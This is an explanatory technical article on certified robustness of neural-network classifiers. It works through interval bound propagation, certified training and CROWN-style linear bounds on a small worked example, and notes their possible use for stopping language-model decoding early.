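# Certified robustness by interval, linear and zonotope bounds, and its use for stopping language-model decoding early

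## What it means to certify a classifier's answer

Certified robustness is a branch of neural-network verification. Its methods prove that a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers developed them in response to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Much of the early work concerned small image classifiers and aircraft controllers. A language model is also a classifier, because at each step it chooses one token, a word or piece of a word, from its vocabulary. A proof of the same kind could in principle show that skipping the model's remaining layers would not change that choice.

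Robustness became the usual property to prove because, unlike correctness, it can be defined exactly. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat in an image or to translate English into Hindi correctly. Robustness requires that a small change to the input leave the answer unchanged.

### The margin condition

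A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the argmax, the index of the largest logit. Many networks then convert the logits to probabilities with softmax, which preserves their order and so leaves the argmax unchanged.

Let a be the class that the network chooses for an input x, and let b be any competitor. The margin of a over b is logit_a minus logit_b. The perturbation set S contains x and every altered version of x that the claim is to cover. The claim is then:

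for every x' in S and every b other than a, logit_a(x') − logit_b(x') > 0.

The inequality is strict, so it also excludes ties. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), treats the claim as a minimization problem, which involves finding the smallest margin over each competitor anywhere in S and checking that it is above zero. A classifier with ten classes has nine such minima, and a language model has one for every token in the vocabulary except the chosen one.

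The most common perturbation set is the L-infinity ball of radius ε, a box containing every input that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. For an image, every pixel may become a little lighter or darker independently of the others. An L2 ball limits the Euclidean distance from x instead, so a large change in one coordinate leaves less room for changes in the rest. Text needs another kind of set because words do not vary continuously. One choice is the synonym set, which contains every sentence that can be made by replacing words with listed synonyms. It is finite but can be enormous. Twenty words with five options each give about 95 trillion sentences. A perturbation set can also consist of a network's internal states, which is the case that matters for a model that stops before its last layer.

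### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [−1, 1]. This square is the L-infinity ball with centre (1, 0) and ε = 1. The network computes

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2),
- logit A = h1 + 2.4 and logit B = h2.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. At the centre, z1 and z2 both equal 1, so A scores 3.4, B scores 1 and the margin is 2.4. Over the whole square, z1 and z2 each range from −1 to 3. Both ReLU units are therefore unstable neurons, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive within the perturbation set.

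The margin is h1 + 2.4 − h2. It is linear once the sign of each ReLU input is fixed, and there are only four combinations of signs to check.

| z1 | z2 | Margin | Smallest value in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2.4 + 2·x2 | 0.4, wherever x2 = −1 and x1 is between 1 and 2 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | 2.4 − x1 + x2 | 0.4, at (1, −1) |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | 2.4 + x1 + x2 | 2.4, at (0, 0) |
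| at most 0 | at most 0 | 2.4 | 2.4, at (0, 0), the only such point |

The exact minimum is 0.4, so A wins everywhere in the square.

A shorter argument gives the same number. Raising the input of a ReLU raises its output by at most the same amount. Since z2 − z1 = −2·x2, which is at most 2, h2 can exceed h1 by at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.4. For a ball of radius ε around the same centre, the minimum margin is 2.4 − 2ε, so class A wins for any ε below 1.2.

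### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that changes the answer, usually by gradient descent on the margin. Finding such an input disproves the claim, but the claim may still be false if the attack finds none.

In the example, the gradient at the centre leads straight to (1, −1), where the margin is 0.4. This is the true minimum, but the search does not prove it. If the constant in logit A were 1.9 instead of 2.4, the minimum would be −0.1, and B would win in a thin strip along the lower edge of the square, covering about 1.3% of its area. Fifty random test points would all miss the strip about half the time. In an image classifier with thousands of inputs, the region where the answer changes can be a far smaller fraction of the whole.

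*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that many published defences turned out to be ineffective once researchers tried more advanced attacks. Attacks are still useful because the closest successful one gives an upper limit on the radius that anyone could certify, while a proof gives a lower limit.

### Why exact verification is NP-hard

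The table above follows an exact verification algorithm, which fixes the state of every unstable neuron, solves the remaining linear problem, and repeats this for every combination of states. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2^n combinations, so two neurons gave four. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified aircraft networks with 300 ReLU units each, which allows up to 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number.

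Cleverer algorithms skip most of the combinations, but probably none can be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Whether a counterexample exists is one such question, since anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

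Katz and colleagues argued for NP-hardness by translating 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". One component of their translation was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted every value in between. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof and then reduced the construction to a single hidden layer.

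1. Each of the n variables becomes an input x_i between 0 and 1. Two ReLU units compute ReLU(1/2 − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − 1/2), the distance of x_i from 1/2. This reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. Each clause becomes one ReLU unit that computes ReLU(1 − s), where s adds x_i for each plain variable in the clause and 1 − x_i for each negated one. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
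3. The output y is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the clause terms. It never exceeds n/2, and it equals n/2 exactly when the inputs form a satisfying assignment.

To turn this into a certification query, let logit_b be y and logit_a be the constant n/2. The inputs fill the L-infinity ball of radius 1/2 around the point whose coordinates are all 1/2, and the classifier picks a at that point. The margin n/2 − y is positive over the whole ball exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast exact verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

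Verification remains hard even for shallow or narrow networks. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it is hard with one hidden layer and one output for every input region that contains an open set, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer and not the shape of the region. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. They obtained a similar result, with a small numerical tolerance, at width six for smooth activations such as GELU and Swish. However, Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded.

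Some older papers also stated how long verification must take. They relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation removed the support for these results, including a running-time bound by Weng and colleagues for approximate verification. The NP-hardness results stand because they assume only that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. The new algorithm is unlikely to make verifiers faster, since Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use.

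NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular queries can be much easier. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 alters the advice to the pilot. For changes of up to 0.1 around the same input, the proof took about four hours. Verification time also depends on how the network was trained. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), exact verification by mixed-integer programming is fast for networks trained with a verification objective and much slower for normally trained ones.

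### Why a lower bound is enough

The claim requires only that the smallest margin be above zero, so proving it does not require the margin's exact value. It is enough to compute a positive number L that is guaranteed to be no larger than the smallest margin. In the example, where the smallest margin is 0.4, a bound of 0.1 would prove the claim. A bound of −0.1 would not, even though the claim is true.

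Such bounds come from relaxations, which are simpler sets or functions that enclose the true ones. For instance, the input–output pairs of a ReLU unit with inputs in [−1, 3] lie on a bent line, and a triangle that contains this line is a relaxation of it. Minimizing the margin over the larger set gives a value no greater than the true minimum, so the result is a valid lower bound. A looser enclosure puts this bound further below the true minimum.

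A certificate is a computed proof that every margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set. A query can end in three ways:

- **Certified:** the lower bound on every margin is positive.
- **Refuted:** the method has found an input in the set for which a does not win.
- **Unknown:** at least one lower bound is zero or negative, and the method has not found a counterexample. The claim may be true, with bounds too loose to prove it, or it may be false.

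A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), complete verifiers have to use branch and bound, which splits a query into smaller ones and takes exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers use a relaxation computable in polynomial time, but return "unknown" on some queries.

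On small networks, Weng and colleagues certified radii more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, which finds the exact radii, but theirs were two to three times smaller. Their method also handled networks with over 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on a single processor core. However, they proved that for perturbations measured by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the exact one on every network unless P equals NP. Here n is the number of neurons, so for 10,000 neurons the factor is about nine.

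Interval, linear and zonotope bounds certify claims about a network deterministically, without sampling. Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier, which answers with the class the network picks most often when random noise is added to the input. The method estimates those frequencies by sampling, so its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, for example 0.1%.

### What a certificate leaves open

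A certified answer can still be wrong. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but very inaccurate. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the true label in the margin condition instead of the network's own choice, so a misclassified input can never pass. This is possible on a labelled test set but not in use, when the true label is not yet available.

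A certificate also does not cover anything outside the perturbation set. In the example, the point (2, −1.3) lies just below the square, and there B scores higher, 3.3 to 3.1. Each certificate applies only to one original input. Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once but succeeded only on small networks. Even within the set, the guarantee depends on computing the bounds without rounding errors or software faults.

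The set of inputs that a certificate covers may be a poor match for the changes that matter. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixel values by a large amount, so a small L-infinity ball excludes the rotated image, although a person would see the same car. Singh and colleagues treat rotation as a separate property with its own set of inputs. A set can also include too much. A list of synonyms may contain a word that reverses the meaning of a particular sentence, and a certificate over that set would then prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when it should change.

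## Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute a lower bound on the margin, and it takes the least computation. It encloses the possible values of each neuron in an interval and carries these intervals forward layer by layer. The intervals of one layer form an axis-aligned box, which contains every combination of values that the layer can take over the perturbation set and usually many that it cannot.

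### The rules for one layer

An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. Write each input interval as a centre c_j and a radius r_j, which is half its width. The input is then c_j + r_j·t_j for some t_j between −1 and 1, and output i equals

Σ_j W_ij·c_j + b_i + Σ_j W_ij·r_j·t_j.

Only the last sum varies. It is largest when every t_j has the same sign as W_ij, which gives Σ_j |W_ij|·r_j, and smallest when every sign is reversed. The rule for the whole layer is therefore

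- new centre = Wc + b,
- new radius = |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W.

An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, is smallest at the lower end of its input interval and largest at the upper end. Applying the function to both endpoints gives the output interval. GELU and Swish fall to a minimum below zero before they rise, so their lower bound is that minimum whenever the input interval contains the point where it occurs.

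Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, note that the centre-and-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, whereas the endpoint form would need four. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network.

### A true claim that IBP cannot prove

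Applied to the example network, the rules give these intervals:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| z1 and z2 | 1 | 2 | [−1, 3] |
| h1 and h2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | [0, 3] |
| logit A | 3.9 | 1.5 | [2.4, 5.4] |
| logit B | 1.5 | 1.5 | [0, 3] |

The lower bound on the margin is the smallest logit A minus the largest logit B, or 2.4 − 3 = −0.6. The true minimum is 0.4, so the claim holds, but IBP returns "unknown" because its bound is negative. Around the same centre, IBP certifies class A up to a radius of 0.7, but A actually wins up to 1.2.

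Every interval in the table is as narrow as possible, and the error arises when the last step combines two of them. The bound of −0.6 comes from setting h1 to 0 and h2 to 3, but h2 reaches 3 only at the point (2, −1), where h1 is 1. Both hidden units depend on the same two inputs, and separate intervals do not capture this. Similarly, if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

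For networks made only of linear layers, IBP's loss of precision has an exact formula. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that the true output radius of two layers is |W2·W1|r, while IBP gives |W2|·|W1|·r. The true formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. Without its ReLUs, the example would have the margin 2.4 + z1 − z2, in which x1 cancels, leaving 2.4 + 2·x2 with a radius of 2. IBP instead adds the two contributions of x1 and gets a radius of 4, hence a lower bound of −1.6. The ReLUs raise IBP's lower bound to −0.6 by cutting off the negative parts of both intervals.

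### Bounding the difference of logits

Some of this loss is easy to avoid. Suppose a network's two logits are h + 1 and h, with h in [0, 3]. Their intervals, [1, 4] and [0, 3], overlap, and subtracting them gives a lower bound of 1 − 3 = −2 on the difference between the first logit and the second, even though that difference is always exactly 1.

The remedy is to treat the margin as the output of the last layer. If w_a and w_b are the rows of the last weight matrix for the chosen class and a competitor, the margin is (w_a − w_b)·h plus the difference of the two biases. Applying the affine rule to w_a − w_b cancels the parts the two rows share before taking absolute values. For the logits h + 1 and h, the difference between the rows is zero, so the bound is exactly 1. The bound in the running example stays the same, because logit A depends only on h1 and logit B only on h2.

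Gowal and colleagues found that training with this form of the bound on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.4 lowered the share of test images that IBP failed to certify from 30.1% to 26.2% for their smallest network, and from 18.3% to 18.0% for their largest. A language model needs one difference row for every competing token, which takes about as much arithmetic as one more multiplication by its output matrix.

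### How the looseness compounds

Merging the last layer with the margin does not tighten the bounds at earlier layers. At each of those layers, IBP draws a new box around the previous result. The box includes points the network can never reach, and the next layer enlarges this excess region too. This is called the wrapping effect.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, show how severe it can be, using an example adapted from Ramon Moore's work on interval arithmetic in the 1960s. A state with two coordinates, p and q, receives an input x between −ε and ε at every step:

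- new p = 0.6·(p + q) + x/2,
- new q = 0.6·(q − p) + x/2.

Apart from the input, each step turns the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.85. The effect of old inputs therefore fades, and the state stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But turning a square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, and the upright square around that diamond is √2 times as wide as the original. The box therefore grows by about 20% per step (0.85 × √2 ≈ 1.2), even though the true set shrinks. Its radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which is about 13ε after ten steps and about 200 million ε after a hundred.

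Ordinary deep networks have the same problem. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius of an output divided by the radius that IBP computes, so a tightness of 1 means the IBP interval is exactly as wide as it should be. For two linear layers with random weights and 500 units between them, they calculated a tightness of 0.056, which makes the IBP interval about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls as the inverse square root of the width and exponentially with depth. By their formula, six such layers would give intervals more than 5,000 times too wide. IBP therefore cannot give useful bounds for a wide, deep network that was not trained for it, unless the perturbation set is tiny.

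### Training a network to suit the bounds

One way to tighten IBP's bounds is to adjust the network's weights during training. This is possible because IBP consists of matrix products and simple functions, so its bounds have gradients.

Gowal and colleagues first build a vector of worst-case logits, in which the true class has its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. The training loss is

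κ · (loss on the ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case logits),

where both losses are cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the right class. The weight κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and falls linearly to 0.5 or 0. Over the same steps, ε rises from 0 to its final value. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this meant 5,000 steps of ordinary training and 50,000 steps of gradual change, out of 100,000 in all. The final ε was 10% larger than the one used in testing.

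The gradual increase in ε is essential. In the same MNIST experiment with ε = 0.4, no network trained without it exceeded 11.35% accuracy, about the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. At full ε, an untrained network's bounds are too wide to give useful gradients.

The method is also fast. An epoch on MNIST took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training, which trains on inputs found by an attack. An earlier certified method with tighter bounds took two minutes.

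IBP's bounds became fairly tight after training. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of the work, compared IBP with a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which needs far more computation. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a change of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per colour value, IBP certified 31.6% of the test images and the mixed-integer verifier certified 32.0%. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%.

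However, the networks were much less accurate. The one for ε = 8/255 misclassified 50.5% of unaltered test images, compared with 16.7% for an ordinarily trained network. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255, the error rose from 48.8% to 84.0%, and IBP certified only about 6% of images.

### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

Experiments have repeatedly shown that tighter bounds make worse training targets, contrary to expectation. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound and tested each trained version at ε = 0.3. With IBP training, 86.8% of images were certified, compared with 70.2% for CROWN, a linear-bound method, and 69.8% for DeepZ, a zonotope method. On an ordinarily trained network, the order was reversed, and IBP certified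 the fewest images by a wide margin.

The study traced the reversal to the optimizer. If training always found the best possible weights, a strictly tighter bound could never certify fewer images. But gradient descent doesn't always find them, and it works poorly when the loss jumps or responds erratically to small changes in the weights. For each unstable neuron, CROWN uses one of two lower bounds, depending on whether more of the input interval lies above or below zero. A tiny weight change can switch the bound and make the loss jump. IBP's bounds change continuously, and the study found them less sensitive to the weights as well.

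Mao and colleagues instead studied how IBP training changes the network. They proved that interval bounds through two linear layers are exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them have the same sign. The sign of a path is the sign of the product of its weights. In the running example without ReLUs, all the looseness comes from x1, whose paths to the margin have opposite signs, while both paths from x2 are positive. Training can remove the looseness by making the signs agree, but this severely limits what the network can compute. When the combined matrix of the two layers is d × d with no zero entries, only 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 out of 100.

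In their measurements on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, adversarial training gave 81.2% accuracy on unaltered images and a tightness of only 0.001. IBP training raised tightness to 0.80 but lowered accuracy to 63.0%, with 51.3% certified. A third method, SABR, beat IBP on both accuracy (75.6%) and certified accuracy (57.7%), with a tightness of just 0.18. During training, SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example rather than the whole perturbation set. The training loss is therefore no longer a sound bound, but the final certificates are still valid because a separate, complete verifier produces them.

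At ε = 8/255, SABR's advantage almost disappeared: its certified accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 31.0% for IBP. Large perturbations seem to require high tightness, whereas at small ones IBP restricts the network more than necessary.

IBP training changes a network's weights and therefore its answers, so it cannot be used to prove anything about the choices of an existing language model that must stay unchanged.

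### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct class throughout the perturbation set. The leading training methods for ReLU networks still rely on IBP, usually combined with adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced one such method, AD-CERT. It first trains a teacher network adversarially. A student network of the same design then learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities, even on attacked images, while an IBP term in the loss keeps the student's bounds tight.

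The table compares AD-CERT with plain IBP. The IBP figures come from *CTBENCH* (2024), a library that tunes and tests certified training methods under the same conditions. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset | ε | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.87% | 98.26% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
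| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

SortNet does better at one of these settings, with 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It replaces ReLU layers with an architecture whose outputs cannot change more than its inputs do.

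The teachers show that a network can be more robust to attacks but much harder to certify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher withstood a standard set of strong attacks on 42.0% of test images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student withstood the attacks on only 36.7% of images, but the verifier certified nearly all of those it withstood. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which describes a related method called CC-DIST, reports the same pattern on the first 500 test images of each benchmark. CC-DIST has higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT (81.55% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255) but slightly lower certified accuracy (64.60%).

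Small leads of recent methods over older ones could disappear with better tuning of the older methods. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, AD-CERT beats the best earlier ReLU method by an average of 0.37 percentage points. *CTBENCH* had already found that much of the claimed advantage of newer methods vanished once the older ones were tuned as carefully. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, then searched for the best settings of four methods, including IBP and SABR, over the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Their settings improved on nearly all published results for these methods, including most of those in *CTBENCH*, which were the main comparison for AD-CERT.

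Kaulen and colleagues also found little progress at large ε. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best choices for higher clean accuracy. They criticize the common habit of tuning on the test set, though they followed it in their main experiments for comparability. When they tuned on separate images, every method gave worse results.

### Text of unlimited length

A model that reads text one token at a time repeats the same kind of step, so any wrapping could build up without limit. Xie and Alanwar found that whether IBP can still handle such a model when the context (the text before the input) is arbitrarily long depends on how the model updates its state.

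In Mamba, a state-space model, the state consists of many separate channels. At each token, a channel computes

new state = a · old state + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and u depend on the current and recent tokens. Multiplying an interval by a positive number only rescales it, and no channel mixes with another during the update. Once the intervals for a and u are known, interval arithmetic can therefore follow the state without any further loss, however many steps there are. The same holds for two related designs, real-valued S4D and minGRU. All the looseness comes from computing a and u.

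Other models behave like the rotating example above. Some state-space models use complex numbers, which rotate the state at each step, so boxes can grow without limit while disks do not. In the older LSTM and GRU networks, the gates that control what the network remembers depend on the previous state, and matrices mix the state's coordinates. In one constructed LSTM, the true range of states shrinks in proportion to ε, but the interval settles at a width of at least 0.94 no matter how small ε is.

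To test this on trained models, they used small two-layer networks that classify film reviews, and fixed their criteria for success before the main runs. One experiment placed up to 4,096 tokens of neutral text before each of 200 reviews and allowed a tiny change to every token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network. They then divided the margin that IBP lost by the loss predicted from the network's true sensitivity. Across ten models of the Mamba, S4D and minGRU types, this ratio barely grew with length, and its median at 4,096 tokens was 0.69 to 1.06 times its median at 256. The ratio was large from the start in ordinarily trained models, ranging from about 500 to 178,000, but certified training brought it down to about 2.

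In the models with complex numbers, the ratio was about 10^65 even without any neutral text. From 1,024 tokens on, the bounds usually exceeded the largest number the computer could store. Using disks for the same networks kept the ratio between 5,200 and 6,200.

In the gated networks, the largest change to a single token that IBP could certify shrank quickly with the token's distance from the end of the text. At 16 steps back, this radius was at most about a ten-thousandth of its value for the nearest token, and from 128 steps on, IBP certified nothing. In the typical network, the effect of the change faded, but the interval bounds on it grew by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.3 per token. In Mamba, the certifiable radius instead grew 10 to 18 times between distances of 1 and 1,024, because a distant token has less influence. Zonotopes and CROWN certified changes further back in the gated networks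 but required more computation.

Finite boxes can still be too wide to certify much. One certificate applies when a passage is repeated any number of times before the review and each copy can be changed separately. For ordinarily trained models, it covered at most 0.5% of reviews, even with changes as small as 10^−8. A separate certificate for infinitely many copies covered 84% to 93.5% of reviews, but it does not apply to any finite number of copies.

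Standard IBP training did not reliably fix this, because it uses texts of limited length. Training can lower the loss by making some channels in Mamba and minGRU so slow that a change has little effect before the text ends, but the effect still builds up over a longer text. Xie and Alanwar therefore added the certificate for any number of copies to the training loss and limited how slow a channel could be. The minGRU models then reached 83.7% clean accuracy, and the certificate covered 72.2% of reviews when any word could be replaced by listed synonyms. With the same changes to training, two of three Mamba models fell below 78% clean accuracy.

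The training that produced these guarantees also weakened the models' memory. After 4,096 tokens of neutral text, they retained no detectable trace of the review. The guarantees also covered only a narrow class of contexts. The method certified 75.7% of reviews for minGRU and 85.5% for Mamba when the context was a single token repeated any number of times, but it certified none when the context could be any sequence drawn from a list of eight tokens.

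## Linear bounds: CROWN and the LiRPA family

Linear bounds keep track of how different neurons depend on the same inputs, which IBP's separate intervals do not. They enclose each quantity in the network between two linear functions of the input, so the effects of one input through different neurons can cancel before the final minimization. This family of methods is called linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced its best-known member, CROWN. DeepPoly, a method from abstract interpretation, is nearly identical to CROWN.

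### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0, so neither case needs a relaxation. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, CROWN uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval, and the lower line passes through the bend at the origin. In the example, l = −1 and u = 3 for both hidden units, so the upper line is 0.75(z + 1).

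Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This rule minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, the rule gives α = 1, which leaves an area of 0.5, compared with 4.5 for α = 0. Fast-Lin, an earlier method by Weng and colleagues, gives both lines the slope u/(u − l). In the example, that slope is 0.75 and the area is 1.5.

CROWN also handles smooth activation functions. The graphs of tanh, the sigmoid and arctan bend upwards below zero and downwards above it. If a neuron's input interval lies on one side of zero, the chord between its endpoints bounds the function from one direction and any tangent bounds it from the other. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point to the right of zero, which CROWN finds by binary search. The lower line is built the same way from the right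 end. Certifying networks with these functions took about 20% longer than certifying ReLU networks.

### From the margin back to the input

CROWN starts at the margin and works backwards:

1. It writes the margin as Σ c_i·h_i + d, a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each unstable h_i with one of its two lines. A lower bound on the sum needs the lower line where c_i is positive and the upper line where c_i is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.
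3. It substitutes the affine formula for each z_i and collects the terms. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the input remains.

The margin is then at least A·x + k for every x in the perturbation set, where A holds the final coefficients and k is a constant. Over a ball of radius ε around x0, the smallest value of this function is

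A·x0 + k − ε‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. For an L-infinity ball, it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For an L2 ball it is their Euclidean length, and for an L1 ball it is the largest absolute value.

In the example, the margin is h1 − h2 + 2.4. The coefficient of h1 is positive, so CROWN uses the lower line, which is z1 when α = 1. The coefficient of h2 is negative, so it uses the upper line, 0.75(z2 + 1). This gives

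margin ≥ z1 − 0.75·z2 + 1.65 = 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 1.65.

At the centre (1, 0), the right-hand side is 1.9. The coefficients add up to 2, so the minimum over the square is 1.9 − 2 = −0.1. CROWN therefore returns "unknown", although its bound is half as far from the true minimum of 0.4 as IBP's bound of −0.6. The improvement comes from x1, whose effects through the two hidden units now mostly cancel.

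The same linear function certifies the disc of radius 1 around the centre. The disc lies inside the square, so the lines are valid there too. The Euclidean length of the coefficients is about 1.77, so the margin on the disc is at least 0.13.

### Where l and u come from

The backward pass cannot start until every unstable neuron has its l and u. The interval rule gives these exactly for the first hidden layer. For each later layer, CROWN treats every neuron in turn as the network's output and runs the backward pass from there to the input, using the bounds already computed for earlier layers.

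These intermediate bounds account for most of the computation. In a network with m layers of n neurons each, bounding layer k takes on the order of k·n³ operations, so the whole calculation takes on the order of m²n³. IBP takes about m·n². CROWN therefore does roughly mn times as much arithmetic, where mn is the number of neurons. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 10,000 times as much.

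Any valid l and u keep the method sound, so IBP could supply them with less computation, but wider intervals raise the upper line. The line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|). This gap is 0.75 for the interval [−1, 3] and 1.33 for [−2, 4].

Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified an average L-infinity radius of 0.00169 in 17 seconds. Fast-Lin took nine seconds but certified only 0.00134. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even CROWN's radius is less than half of one brightness level out of 255.

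### α-CROWN: choosing the slopes to suit the margin

The area rule looks at one neuron at a time, and the line with the smallest area does not always give the best bound on the margin. With α left open, the example gives

margin ≥ (α − 0.75)·x1 + (α + 0.75)·x2 + 1.65.

The minimum over the square is α − 0.6 when α is at most 0.75, and 0.9 − α when it is larger. The best choice is α = 0.75, which removes x1 and leaves 1.5·x2 + 1.65. The minimum of this expression is 0.15, which certifies the claim. Any α between 0.6 and 0.9 would also certify it, while α = 0 gives −0.6, the same as IBP.

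Fast-Lin's fixed slope happens to be ideal here, but on the larger networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the area rule certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent on the lower bound. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so the search can stop at any time and still return a sound result. It also adjusts the slopes used for the intermediate bounds, since a tighter l or u lowers the upper line.

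### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

The best bound so far is 0.15, and no choice of lines can improve it. For a single ReLU with a given l and u, the tightest convex enclosure is the triangle bounded by the lines h = 0, h = z and the upper line. At the point (1, −1), z1 is 0 and z2 is 2. The two triangles include h1 = 0 and h2 = 2.25 at this point, although the true value of h2 is 2, and these values give a margin of 0 − 2.25 + 2.4 = 0.15. Any bound that holds throughout both triangles must hold for these values, so it cannot exceed 0.15.

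The triangles leave out a relation between the two neurons. By the short argument for the exact minimum, h2 can exceed h1 by at most 2 in this square, which rules out the false combination. A relaxation that encloses each neuron separately cannot express this relation.

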